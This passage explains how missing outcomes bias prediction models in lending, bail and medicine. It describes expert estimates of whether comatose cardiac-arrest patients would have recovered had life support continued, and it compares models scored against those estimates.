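Collecting missing outcomes never requires rejecting anyone at random, because a lender doesn't observe an outcome when it rejects someone. It can keep all its approvals and randomly approve some of the people it would have refused. Kilbertus and colleagues also point out that randomly refusing people who are expected to repay would look wasteful to the bank and unfair to the applicants.

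Extra loans are among the easier cases. The lender pays for most of the defaults, can decide in advance how much to spend, and gives the borrowers something they asked for. But a default may leave a borrower with debts and a worse credit record, so there is a case for excluding loans that the applicant almost certainly can't repay. The lender would then have to report a range for the excluded group. For medical tests, the risk depends on the procedure. An extra blood test is usually a minor inconvenience, but an angiogram is hard to justify for a patient with no symptoms.

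Bail is different because people other than the defendant bear much of the risk. Kilbertus and colleagues consider it unacceptable or unethical to make these decisions entirely at random. Randomly releasing some of the defendants a judge would otherwise jail is less extreme, but the victims of any crimes they commit never agreed to take part. Detaining people at random would be worse, since it would deprive them of liberty without revealing any missing outcomes. Researchers can instead use the random assignment of judges, or randomize only whether the judge sees a piece of advice.

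Most corrections need data on rejected applicants, and Kozodoi and colleagues acknowledge that even storing such data can conflict with people's privacy.

### Asking experts what would have happened

Many patients who reach the hospital after a cardiac arrest are in a coma, and doctors often withdraw life support because they expect a poor recovery. Nobody can then observe whether the patient would have woken up. Some studies come from places where law or custom discourages withdrawal, so researchers can observe more outcomes, but doctors there may still treat patients less intensively if they expect them to die.

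Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, had experts estimate the missing outcomes instead. Of 2,391 comatose patients at one American center, 620 woke up and survived to leave the hospital, 340 had a known poor outcome, and 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support or after complications such as organ failure. Groups of three or four, drawn from 38 experts, reviewed each of these 1,431 uncertain cases by video call. Each expert then independently estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving the hospital alive if treatment had continued. This took 1,032 hours of experts' time, or about 43 minutes per patient.

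All the experts put the chance below 1% for 36% of these patients and at 1% or more for 16%. For the other 48%, they disagreed about whether it was below 1%. They agreed more at higher thresholds, with every expert putting the chance below 10% for 86% of the patients.

These estimates can narrow a range considerably. With no assumptions, the share of all patients who would have recovered with continued treatment could be anywhere from 26% to 86%. Every expert put the chance of recovery below 5% for 988 of the uncertain patients and below 10% for another 240. If no patient's chance was higher than the most optimistic expert's estimate, the expected overall recovery rate is at most about 37%, even if all the remaining 203 would have recovered.

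The experts' accuracy is harder to establish. When they reviewed 34 cases again at least a year later, they usually chose the same answer or one close to it. They also gave a median chance of recovery above 50% to 30 patients who had recovered. But these results don't test their estimates for patients who died after treatment stopped. The experts knew those patients had died, and they had trained in hospitals where such deaths seem to confirm the original prognosis. Experts at the hospital that treated the patients were also more pessimistic than the others.

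*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* uses the experts' estimates to compare models on a nearly identical group of patients. Besides accuracy on known outcomes, it scores agreement with the experts on the other patients:

| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
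| Neural network trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate weight on experts' estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Heavy weight on experts' estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

AUC alone does not distinguish the three models. The first model's estimates of the uncertain patients' chances of recovery differ from the experts' by about 41 percentage points on average. The last model's estimates are close to the experts', but its Brier score on known outcomes is worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving everyone a 50% chance.

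Agreement with experts is also a weak test by itself. The experts thought most of the uncertain patients had very little chance of recovery, so a model can score well just by predicting low chances for them. For all three of the other model types in the study, models trained as if none of these patients would have recovered agreed more closely with the experts than models trained on the experts' own average estimates. A hospital could use the expert scores to notice that a model predicts much higher chances of recovery than doctors do for patients whose treatment stopped, but not to determine whether the model or the doctors are right.
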